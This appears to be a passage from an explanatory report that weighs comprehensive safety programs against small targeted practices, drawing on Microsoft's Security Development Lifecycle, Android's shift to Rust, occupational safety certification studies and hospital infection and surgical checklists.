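Weick's example is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who had a mandate to clean up every part of the environment. On the agency's first day, he instead announced lawsuits against five major cities over water pollution, using an obscure 80-year-old law. The agency's quick progress prepared the way for a long series of successes.

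Small wins also survive interruptions. Weick quotes a fable about someone counting a thousand sheets of paper who loses count whenever interrupted. Counting them in one sequence risks losing a count of up to 999, but sorting them into stacks of 100 reduces the worst loss to 108, which is 99 loose sheets plus nine stacks to recount. A company that has finished five of ten separate repairs keeps their benefit if a new manager cancels the program, while one that is halfway through writing a standard may have nothing in use.

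Weick drew on psychological research, but he chose his cases to illustrate the idea and did not count small wins that led nowhere. His account fits what happened at Facebook but does not prove that small wins caused it.

### Do easy practices crowd out necessary ones?

Weick noted that the next problem people can solve is rarely the next logical step. Ruckelshaus, for example, began with water pollution even though air pollution was more visible. At a company facing a new threat, a run of easy successes might therefore use up the time and money that a harder safeguard needs.

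*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that other companies use in their products, or with the systems that assemble the finished software. In 2022 and 2023, Williams interviewed 61 practitioners at nine organizations that were working to prevent such attacks. The study scored each organization on 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully implemented).

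| Task or group of tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Authentication in the development environment | 1.00 |
| Automated security scanning | 0.97 |
| Security training for each job role | 0.97 |
| Protecting the systems that assemble software (seven tasks) | 0.42 |
| Managing outside components (two tasks) | 0.24 |
| Choosing safe outside components (five tasks) | 0.23 |
| Using suppliers' lists of components | 0.03 |

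Organizations had generally begun the most widely adopted tasks before they turned their attention to supply-chain attacks. The tasks aimed most directly at these newer attacks were less widely adopted. Developers could often bring in an outside component without anyone checking it, partly because they were under pressure to deliver new features quickly. An effective check adds a step to their work, so it may meet the same resistance as Infer's nightly list unless a tool makes it nearly automatic.

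The lag may have causes other than crowding out, however. The newer tasks had been a priority for less time, and some were difficult or expensive. For example, a company can check for tampering by building the same software twice and comparing the results bit by bit, but the organizations said this took too much time and computing. Williams and Migues also scored each organization only once, which doesn't show whether effort on the older tasks reduced effort on the newer ones.

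Some evidence points the other way. Williams and Migues also looked at ten tasks that another study, co-written by Williams, had ranked as the most important defenses against the techniques used in three major supply-chain incidents. Six had average scores above 0.8, including familiar measures such as monitoring systems and limiting access by job role. General security practices can therefore provide some protection against attacks that their adopters did not have in mind. In the BSIMM data, prevention and detection activities both rose after 2015, so growth in one did not require cuts in the other.

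Companies can also adapt a practice they already have. Black Duck (2026), a security company that runs the BSIMM program, reports a 10% rise in organizations adding custom rules to their automated code-review tools to catch faults specific to AI-generated code. It also reports that nearly 30% more organizations now produce lists of the components in their software, an increase it attributes to regulation. Such lists may go unused, though, as only one of the nine organizations in the 2025 study had begun to examine the lists for components it used.

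Small repairs could crowd out a more valuable project even at a well-run company. Suppose an AI company's security team has ten weeks of working time each quarter. Ten small filter repairs come up every quarter, each taking a week and preventing 2 units of harm. A system to protect the model's weights would take 20 weeks and prevent 100 units, but only once it was finished. The system is the better use of time because it prevents 5 units per week of work, compared with 2 for the repairs. But if managers judge the team by what it completes each quarter, the team will always choose the repairs. If the team set aside four weeks a quarter for the system, it would finish in five quarters and skip 20 repairs, which would have prevented 40 units of harm.

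One remedy is to choose tasks by the harm they address. Facebook's developers began work on Zoncolan by going through a list of the company's severe security bugs and asking how a tool could have caught each one. Many of the bugs could no longer occur, so the team focused on the kinds that still could. Starting from past bugs works for dangers that resemble them.

Adopting a comprehensive framework would not have solved the problem either. Williams and Migues consider it infeasible for an organization to carry out every task in the frameworks, because staff can absorb only so much change at once. None of the ten frameworks included one of the ten top-ranked defenses, scanning the development environment with tools. Williams and the other researchers who produced the ranking had identified that defense by studying how the three attacks worked.

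## Which approach has made software more secure?

There is less evidence on harm than on adoption, but two large companies have published counts of flaws in their software from before and after a major change in how they wrote it. Microsoft required nearly all its product teams to follow a security process. Google's Android team changed the programming language for new code and left most of the old code alone.

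### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

On January 15, 2002, after a year of highly publicized computer viruses, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates told every employee by email that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He cited a change to the Outlook email program as an example of good security work. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), which printed the email, objected in its introduction that Microsoft had made the change only after years of public humiliation.

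Windows Server 2003 and several other products were already nearing completion, so Microsoft began with "security pushes", short periods when teams concentrated on training, code review and testing. According to USENIX's *Musings* (2020), Gates halted work on Windows and sent 7,000 programmers for training. But Microsoft later wrote in its guidance for developers that reliably producing more secure software "requires a comprehensive process". It launched that process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), in July 2004. The SDL became mandatory for software that handled personal or sensitive information, ran in businesses and other organizations, or connected to a network.

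Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe what a product team had to do at each stage:

1. **Requirements.** The team gets an adviser from Microsoft's central security team and sets its security goals.
2. **Design.** It records which features outsiders could attack. It also carries out threat modeling, which means listing what needs protecting, how an attacker might reach it and what would stop them.
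3. **Implementation.** Developers follow coding standards, review one another's code and run static analysis tools like those Facebook later used. They also use fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to expose errors.
4. **Verification.** While customers try a test version, the team holds a security push that includes code carried over from earlier products.
5. **Release.** The central security team conducts a Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is finished.
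6. **Servicing.** The team fixes flaws that people report after release and looks for their causes.

Before release, covered products had to go through the Final Security Review, conducted by people outside the product team. The review gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, and Lipner and Howard say it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". If reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the proper response was to go back and deal with the cause. Lipner and Howard mention no explicit veto for the security team, so its power to delay a product probably depended on executives' support.

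The SDL was broad, but Microsoft changed it in small steps. By 2012, the company was adding requirements every six months and publishing them three months before they took effect. When a team updated an existing product, the current requirements applied only to the new features. Lipner, who helped lead the program, says in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company did not want to impose "needless mandates". He advised other companies to start with the parts of the SDL that addressed their worst problems and to phase in the rest.

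### Did Microsoft's products become more secure?

Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 did in its first year, according to an interview with Howard published by Microsoft (2005). Windows Server 2003 went through a security push and one of the first Final Security Reviews, but this result is not a test of the mandate because Microsoft released the product before the full SDL existed. The first products to go through the whole process came out in November 2005.

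Windows Vista, released to businesses in November 2006, is a better test. Computerworld reported that Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities in Vista's first year, compared with 129 in Windows XP's first year. But Microsoft was no quicker to fix Vista's flaws. At the end of the first year, 30 of them (45%) were still unpatched, compared with 54 of XP's (42%).

Two outside experts quoted in the same article agreed that Vista was more secure than XP but questioned the value of counting bugs. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner thought it mattered more which flaws attackers were targeting and how much trouble customers had installing patches. He also pointed out that companies were slow to switch to Vista. Attackers and researchers have less reason to search a product with fewer users, so some of Vista's flaws may have gone unnoticed for longer.

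Howard, in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, defended flaw counts as "the only concrete metric we have" and said Vista had about half as many flaws as an updated version of XP, despite containing more code. The extra code makes the drop more impressive, but the comparison does not separate the SDL's effect from that of other changes over those five years. Microsoft also had no comparable teams that kept making small fixes without the SDL.

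Tests by someone outside the company avoid part of this problem, because the same person can examine each version in a similar way. Lipner cites fuzz testing by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, which found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010, a fall of 94%. But the SDL also included fuzz testing, so Microsoft's developers had probably already removed many of the errors that fuzz testing is good at finding. The figure may therefore overstate the improvement against other attacks.

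The USENIX editorial is much harsher about the 2002 effort: "It didn't work." It concedes that some things improved and that the spread of worms slowed, but points out that users still had to install patches frequently. That is a demanding standard, since Lipner and Howard never expected the SDL to remove every flaw. Together, the counts and Kaminsky's tests make it likely that Microsoft's products became harder to attack, but they cannot show how much of the gain came from the complete process and how much from a few effective parts. Lipner and Howard's colleagues ranked threat modeling as the most valuable part, but this was their professional opinion, not a measurement.

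### How a stolen key exposed Microsoft's later lapse

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts, traces the break-in to a signing key. Microsoft's systems use such keys to issue digital passes to email accounts, and anyone with a key can make their own.

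Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company had automated key replacement for business accounts but replaced consumer-account keys by hand. It stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual procedure contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old. A separate software flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open business and government accounts.

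The State Department discovered the break-in before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own alert based on a detailed access log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's email. It acknowledged that any one of the failures might be understandable by itself. Pausing a procedure that has just caused an outage, for example, is a sensible first response. But Microsoft was wrong to leave the old key working for two more years without replacing the procedure.

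Most of these failures arose in running an online service, while the SDL's original stages dealt mainly with building and releasing software. A process that was comprehensive when a company wrote it can therefore develop gaps as the business changes. That is a weaker excuse for the flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts, because it was a software mistake of the kind the SDL was mainly meant to find.

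In 2009, a hacking group that investigators later linked to the 2023 break-in at Microsoft attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google responded by redesigning its whole identity system instead of closing only the route the attackers had used. The new design kept a record of the passes Google issued and automated key replacement wherever possible. The Board found that the other major cloud providers had also strengthened their systems against this threat, and that Microsoft had not done enough.

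### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced another broad program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee such work closely, with public deadlines, and suggested delaying new features until security had improved substantially. Gates had asked for much the same 22 years earlier.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says the program aims to improve security "not incrementally, but systemically". TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* observes that the program's six main areas of work look like direct responses to the company's recent security problems. In practice, Microsoft appears to have combined the two approaches, using past incidents to choose its priorities and then applying the remedies across the company.

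Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the program. Five of its 28 objectives were then nearing completion, and 11 more had made significant progress. By July 2026, three had reached their target, three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. Even with great resources and strong outside pressure, a company-wide program can take years to finish.

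Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that sign-in methods resistant to phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their login details, now protect 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. These figures measure adoption, not whether break-ins have become rarer or less damaging. Microsoft concludes that protections last only if staff check them continuously, and nobody had been checking the age of the 2016 key.

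### Android's change of programming language

Google's Android team concentrated on memory-safety errors, which can let a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. Attackers can often use these errors to take control of a device. They occur in languages such as C and C++, while memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, prevent most of them automatically.

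Around 2019, the Android team began to favor memory-safe languages for new code. It left existing C and C++ code mostly untouched, apart from fixing bugs, and made it easier for old and new code to work together. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% that year. The share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

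The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight increase in 2023, so their share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. Google projected 36 memory-safety flaws for the whole of 2024. The team was also improving the safety of its old code during these years, so the change of language may not explain the entire decline.

Google contrasts this approach with three earlier ones: patching flaws after people report them, adding defenses that make flaws harder to exploit, and searching for flaws before attackers find them. All three helped, but they have to continue as long as developers keep introducing flaws. Memory-safety errors still made up about 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry.

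Rust was also convenient for developers. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of Android developers. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25% less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, developers withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Nobody randomly assigned tasks to the two languages, so easier tasks may have gone to Rust. Still, the figures help explain why developers kept adopting Rust, just as developers at Facebook had kept acting on Infer's warnings.

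Google estimates that its Rust code has at least 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The estimate compares one flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, found before public release, with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on one flaw, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even 100 more flaws would raise the Rust rate to only about 20 per million lines.

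That one flaw also shows why the earlier defenses remain useful. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, surrounds certain blocks with guard areas. These would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw, and they made it cause a visible crash that helped engineers identify it.

### Why old code has fewer flaws

Google's decision to leave old code in place rests on a calculation about age. Suppose that people are equally likely to find and fix a given flaw in any month, however long it has been there. The number of flaws in a piece of code then declines exponentially. If the average flaw lasts L years, the share remaining after t years is

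e^(−t/L)

where e is about 2.718. Google uses an average lifetime of 2.5 years, based on flaws in Android and the Chromium browser. After five years the share remaining is e^(−5/2.5), or e^(−2), which is about 13.5%. New code therefore has e², or about 7.4, times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

| Age of code | Share of original flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| New | 100% |
| 1 year | 67% |
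| 2.5 years | 37% |
| 5 years | 13.5% |
| 10 years | 1.8% |

The result depends heavily on the average lifetime. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software whose figures give a ratio of only 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about four years.

Suppose new C++ code contains 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, and a team has time to write a million lines of Rust. Writing a new feature of that size in Rust would avoid nearly all 1,000 flaws. Rewriting a million lines of five-year-old C++ would remove only about 135, and customers would get no new feature. In a simulation using numbers similar to Android's, Google found that flaws could decline sharply even while the total amount of unsafe code grew.

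Each step in this transition was small, but the steps followed one broad decision about all new code. Without that decision, individual teams could have kept choosing C++ whenever it suited their immediate task, and new flaws would have kept appearing. This combination of a broad decision and small steps fits Etzioni's concept of mixed scanning. The decision took effect gradually, since developers did not add more Rust than C++ to Google's own Android code until 2025.

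### Does AI change the calculation?

Google published its figures on decay in 2024. By 2026, AI tools were finding flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software, and far more vulnerabilities were being recorded than a year earlier. Microsoft warns in its July 2026 update that advanced AI can find flaws and combine them into working attacks faster than manual review can keep up.

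These discoveries expose a weakness in the calculation, because an average lifetime based on the flaws people have found leaves out the ones they haven't. Suppose a million lines of new code contain 1,000 flaws that human researchers find after 2.5 years on average, and another 200 that they would almost never find. After five years, about 135 of the first group remain, along with all 200 of the second. The total has fallen from 1,200 to 335, a 3.6-fold reduction instead of the 7.4-fold reduction the simple formula predicts. Once AI tools can find the other 200, people will report many more flaws in old code than the formula predicts, even though the code has not gotten worse.

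Code can also lose its flaws faster if defenders find them sooner and fix them. If AI cut the average lifetime of a flaw from 2.5 years to six months, code would lose the same share of its flaws in one year that it used to lose in five. But attackers can use the same tools, which is one reason AI companies have restricted access to some models that are good at hacking. Users are also exposed until they install each fix, so finding flaws faster than people can repair them may make software less safe for a time.

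Using safe languages for new code remains sound, because they prevent the flaws no matter who is looking for them. Leaving old code alone is harder to justify than it was in 2024, especially for components that attackers can reach over the internet. Microsoft now uses a system of several AI agents to search a cloud service's code, account settings and network together for weaknesses that are dangerous in combination. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so the rate of false alarms was low, but that figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system missed.

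AI also makes flaw counts less useful for comparing approaches. The comparison between Vista and XP depends on people having searched both products about equally hard. A company that starts using a much better search tool may report twice as many flaws even as its products become safer.

### Spending before and after a breach

Counts of actual break-ins avoid some of these problems. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied 2,386 American healthcare organizations using data from 2005 to 2009. They classed a security investment as proactive if an organization made it before a breach, and as reactive if it followed one. They then used a statistical method called a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how these investments were related to the rate of security failures over time.

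Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. Weir and colleagues, summarizing this and a related study by the same researchers, add that organizations that invested proactively went longer before their next breach.

The result is compatible with Barth and colleagues' theorem in favor of reacting to attacks, because that theorem applies best when attacks are frequent. A hospital may have only one or two known breaches in five years, so it has little to learn from, and each breach may expose thousands of patients' records.

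The comparison probably overstates the benefit of proactive spending somewhat. An organization that invests after a breach may have been careless or an attractive target to begin with. A statistical model can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as size, but not for everything that makes one hospital easier to break into than another.

Proactive spending can also be incremental, as when a hospital adds one inexpensive control each year before anything goes wrong. The study is therefore stronger evidence for acting early than for planning everything at once. Android's gradual change of programming language was proactive, while the Secure Future Initiative was largely reactive.

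Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investments had less effect when they came from outside pressure, such as a legal requirement, than when organizations made them voluntarily. This may be because organizations under a mandate buy whatever satisfies the rule, while those that choose for themselves address their own weaknesses. Or voluntary spenders may already care more about security and use what they buy more carefully. Microsoft's SDL was also mandatory, but the company's own leaders ordered it, and each product team got training, tools and an adviser to help carry it out.

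## Do complete safety systems work better than a few targeted practices in medicine and industry?

Researchers in medicine and industrial safety can often compare many sites that adopted a safety practice with many that did not, because hospitals count infections and employers report injuries. Microsoft and Google had no similar company to serve as a comparison when they changed how they wrote software.

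In these fields, the comprehensive approach is usually an occupational health and safety management system. Employers with such a system typically write a safety policy, look for hazards across the whole workplace, train staff, investigate accidents and audit the results. The targeted alternative is a "bundle", a handful of practices that staff carry out every time they do a particular task. Researchers have mostly compared each with usual practice, so any comparison between the two is indirect.

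### Do management systems reduce injuries?

For *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), Robson, Clarke and colleagues searched eight databases for studies of these systems. They found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 were good enough to use and only one was of high quality. The results were generally positive, and none showed harm. But Robson and colleagues made no recommendation for or against the systems, because the studies were few, mostly weak and hard to generalize from.

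The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British center that assesses such reviews, considered this review generally well conducted. According to its summary, the only high-quality study was also the only randomized trial, and it measured whether employers had put a system in place, not whether fewer people got hurt. The review also left out programs aimed at a single risk, so it could not show whether a full system works better than a bundle.

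Later researchers had more data but faced another problem because employers choose whether to adopt a system. If careful employers are more likely to adopt one, workplaces with a system will look safer even if it does nothing.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate these effects for OHSAS 18001, an international standard for safety management systems. The standard requires certain procedures but not any particular injury rate. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. In an earlier version of the study, according to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), each additional injury or illness lowered the odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years by 21%.

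They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose a certified factory goes from 10 injuries a year to 6, while its match goes from 12 to 10. Injuries fell by 4 at the certified factory and by 2 at its match, so the estimated effect of certification is 2 fewer injuries a year. By this method, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

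Matching can still miss hidden differences, as in Kwon and Johnson's study of healthcare breaches. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might seek certification and replace dangerous machines in the same year, but would have replaced the machines even without certification.

Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, found no such improvement after certification in Denmark. They compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The adopters may have been safer all along, or they may have improved early, while preparing for the audit. If they improved early, the system helped, but a comparison that starts two years before certification would miss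 most of the benefit.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a survey of 5,147 firms in Spain and found only a loose relationship between certification and accident rates. Certified firms had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee but more fatal ones, and only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. That difference doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous industries. A construction company, for example, has more fatal accidents than a bank and more reason to show customers a certificate. Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified firms can therefore mislead in either direction.

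### Which parts of a system matter?

Canadian evidence suggests that some parts of a management system matter much more than others. Several provinces run voluntary programs in which employers who pass a safety audit pay lower workers' compensation premiums. In British Columbia and Alberta, certified firms reduced injuries that required time off work by 12% to 14% more than similar firms did, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Certification had no such effect on injuries that did not require time off. One possible reason is that the premium discount encourages firms to bring injured staff back on light duties, which would lower the rate of time-off injuries without preventing any injuries.

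The same researchers looked at audit scores in British Columbia's construction industry. Firms that scored 96% or more had lower injury rates than those that just reached the 80% pass mark. Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference. The most important were investigating and reporting incidents, and assessing and controlling hazards. A firm might therefore get most of the benefit from fewer than half the elements, but it could not have known which ones until someone compared the scores with injuries.

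Results also differ by type of firm. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026), which followed 1,680 Ontario firms for four years, found limited evidence of an overall effect. With COVID-19 claims excluded, injuries that required time off fell by 19% more among manufacturers in the program than among similar firms outside it, and by 8% more among larger firms. There was no clear reduction in healthcare, in construction or among smaller firms, which may have nobody with the time to run a full system.

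Together, these studies suggest that a management system can modestly reduce everyday injuries, at least at larger employers. Estimates of the reduction range from zero to about a fifth.

### Michigan's five practices

Intensive-care units often give patients drugs and fluids through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near a large vein close to the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood this way. In the early 2000s, such infections may have contributed to as many as 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe a program to prevent them, mostly in Michigan. Staff were to follow five practices:

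- wash their hands;
- use full protective barriers, such as gowns and drapes, when inserting the catheter;
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic;
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible;
- remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five practices, and the program's designers chose them because they had the greatest effect on infections and the fewest barriers to adoption.

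Much of the program was meant to make the practices easy to follow and hard to skip. Each unit put the necessary supplies on one cart and used a checklist. Except in emergencies, staff could stop a colleague who missed a step. At the start, only 19% of hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 64% of hospitals had it on the carts. Like moving Infer's warnings into code review, these measures barely changed what staff were supposed to do but made it easier to do on time.

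Pronovost and colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Infection-control staff from outside the unit counted the infections, using a national definition. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the program to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units had no infections in a typical quarter. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

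The study has several weaknesses. Of the 103 units, 48 had no data from before the program, although the reduction was larger among the 53 with a complete record. Nobody watched staff insert catheters, so the study does not show how often they followed the five practices. It also had no comparison group, and infections might have been falling anyway.

The program also went beyond its five practices. The units adopted a daily goals sheet, measures to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and a broader program to improve safety culture. Pronovost and colleagues could not tell how much each part contributed. The Michigan program is therefore good evidence for concentrating on one type of harm, but weaker evidence that a short list of practices is enough to reduce it.

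### Why England's results were harder to interpret

Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a program called Matching Michigan. Intensive-care units joined in four groups at different times, so evaluators could compare units in the program with units still waiting to start.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 (first group to join) |
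| Average at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Comparison group | None | Units waiting to join |
| Who decided how to count infections | The program, using a national definition | Each unit, with guidance from the program |
| The practices | In a checklist new to the units | Already national policy for two years |

The English rate fell by 60%, close to Michigan's 66%. But units waiting to join the program improved just as quickly as units already in it, and infections that patients caught outside intensive care, where the program did not operate, fell at the same rate. If the evaluators had compared only before and after, as in Michigan, they would probably have credited the program with most of the decline.

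Michigan's improvement may also have been part of a wider trend. Pronovost and colleagues argued against this because they saw no similar drop outside the state and the units had started at different times. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, cite stronger evidence from a later randomized trial, in which hospitals that used the program improved faster than the general trend. They also point out that these infections had been declining in the United States since about 1990. The program probably did reduce infections, but perhaps by less than 66%.

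Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied the program in England by spending about 910 hours in 19 intensive-care units and interviewing 98 staff. One of the researchers had been the program's senior clinical lead, though their findings did not favor it. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one changed dramatically because of the program, five used it to strengthen work they had already begun, and 11 attributed little of what they did to it.

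Staff in those 11 units often could not see what was new about the program. The government had promoted nearly all of its practices since 2007, and one senior doctor said the only difference was wearing a hat. Some staff resented it as another order from above. Many units also left out large parts of it. Only two of the 17 consistently used a checklist while inserting catheters, and only three handed out the survey meant to start a discussion about safety.

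Even so, every unit the researchers visited, including the two outside the program, widely used the basic practices. Most units had been improving step by step for years, under pressure from government policy and their own profession. Infections therefore fell even though most units did not adopt the complete program, which favors the incremental approach. But someone had first worked out which practices prevented infections, and the government had spent years pressing every hospital to use them.

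The comparison with waiting units may also understate the program's effect, because staff in those units knew it was coming and some may have started early.

### What local leaders and local data added

Staff in the unit that changed most had believed they had no particular problem with infections. When they began counting for the program, they found that their rate was far worse than they had thought. A young senior doctor then built a team of doctors and nurses, and had an experienced nurse watch each insertion and interrupt if something went wrong. Senior doctors let nurses watch them too, so juniors could see that the rules applied to everyone. Staff reported that infections fell to zero.

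The same kind of data had the opposite effect elsewhere. Some units dismissed a high rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that they didn't need to change anything, even when they had counted poorly.

Low infection counts are easy to misread even when they are accurate. In any given month, almost two-thirds of the English units reported no infections. A unit with 150 catheter-days a month, roughly the Michigan median, and a true rate of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days would average 0.56 infections a month. If infections occur independently, it would have none in about 57% of months. One month without infections is therefore little evidence of whether the unit has improved, and its staff would need at least several months of data to find out.

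According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections. That experience led to a separate organization being set up in 2011 to create a standard national system for counting them. Units with committed leaders seem to have benefited from adapting practices to their own circumstances, but letting units choose how to measure the results made it harder to tell what had worked.

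### Does a checklist work if people only tick the boxes?

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a clearer case of the same list producing different results in different places. The surgical team goes through it together. The steps include confirming the patient's identity and the operation, checking for the risk of serious blood loss, and counting sponges and instruments.

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals and published their results in 2009. *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation of the world health organisation surgical safety checklist in Madagascar* reports that deaths in those hospitals fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. Staff also carried out basic safety steps more often. Poorer hospitals gained the most. The drop in deaths is very large for a checklist that costs almost nothing, which is one reason to suspect that other changes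 contributed.

Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths or complications, according to *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact on perioperative morbidity and mortality in an academic medical center in Chile*. Researchers at the Chilean hospital found that the odds of death were almost 30% lower after it adopted the checklist. They suggest that a checklist may reveal hospitals that have not yet reached a high standard of care. If so, Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve.

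Another explanation is that surgical teams were not really using the list. Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They found that teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. A hospital can therefore report nearly perfect compliance while its surgical teams work much as they did before. If a study of such hospitals finds no benefit, it may show only that requiring the checklist did not change what people did.

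In *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe a program they designed in South Carolina. They accept that checklists save lives but acknowledge that results across whole populations have been uneven. They argue that surgical teams have to change how they behave, and that a checklist alone will not achieve this. Their voluntary program had twelve parts, and each participating hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Even a short checklist can therefore need a fairly comprehensive plan to put it into use.

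Scotland's national results are more encouraging than Ontario's. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of all admissions to Scotland's acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths among surgical patients. Their death rate had been almost flat before the rollout and fell fastest during it. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, and other parts of the program may account for some of the reduction.

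Ontario's result shows that the number of hospitals that have adopted a checklist is a poor measure of success. It does not show that large programs fail, because a national rollout can evidently go well or badly.

### Comparing a bundle with a full system

Michigan's 66% reduction covers only the infections that the bundle was meant to prevent, while the 20% reduction that Viswanathan and colleagues found for the system covers every type of injury and illness at the workplace. The two figures therefore don't show that the bundle was three times as effective.

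Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year, 15 of them caused by one type of machine. A bundle of practices that cuts those 15 by two-thirds prevents 10 injuries, while a management system that cuts all injuries by a fifth prevents 20. The bundle would be the better choice if it cost less than half as much, or if that machine caused more than 30 of the 100 injuries. An employer could also start with the bundle and build the system around it, although each added rule takes up staff time, and too much procedure can weaken safety.

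The evidence for the two also differs in quality. Prior research supported each practice in the Michigan bundle, and the practices affected infections fairly directly, since a clean catheter gives bacteria fewer ways into the blood. A management system works through many steps, from written policy to training to a worker's decisions on the job, and it can fail at any of them.

### Hazards that have not happened yet

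Inserting a catheter is a repeated task that changes little from year to year, so a hospital can find out fairly quickly whether its precautions work. A unit with 150 catheter-days a month would expect about 14 infections a year at Michigan's starting rate and between two and three at the final rate, a difference staff could see within a year.

When a disaster is rare, a company gets little feedback on whether its safeguards work. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of losing its most capable model's weights to a thief, and a new safeguard cuts this to 0.5%. The company would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a theft if it did nothing, and about a 95% chance with the safeguard, so it could learn almost nothing from ten years without a theft about whether the money was well spent.

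The Michigan program also depended on knowledge that exists only for familiar hazards. Doctors had treated many infected patients before anyone could pick out the five best practices. Pronovost and colleagues add that they could count infections only because Congress had paid for a national monitoring system and hospitals employed people to count them. They say most other patient safety problems had nothing similar. This supports Short's objection to Wildavsky that learning from mistakes depends on someone having planned and paid for a way to notice them.

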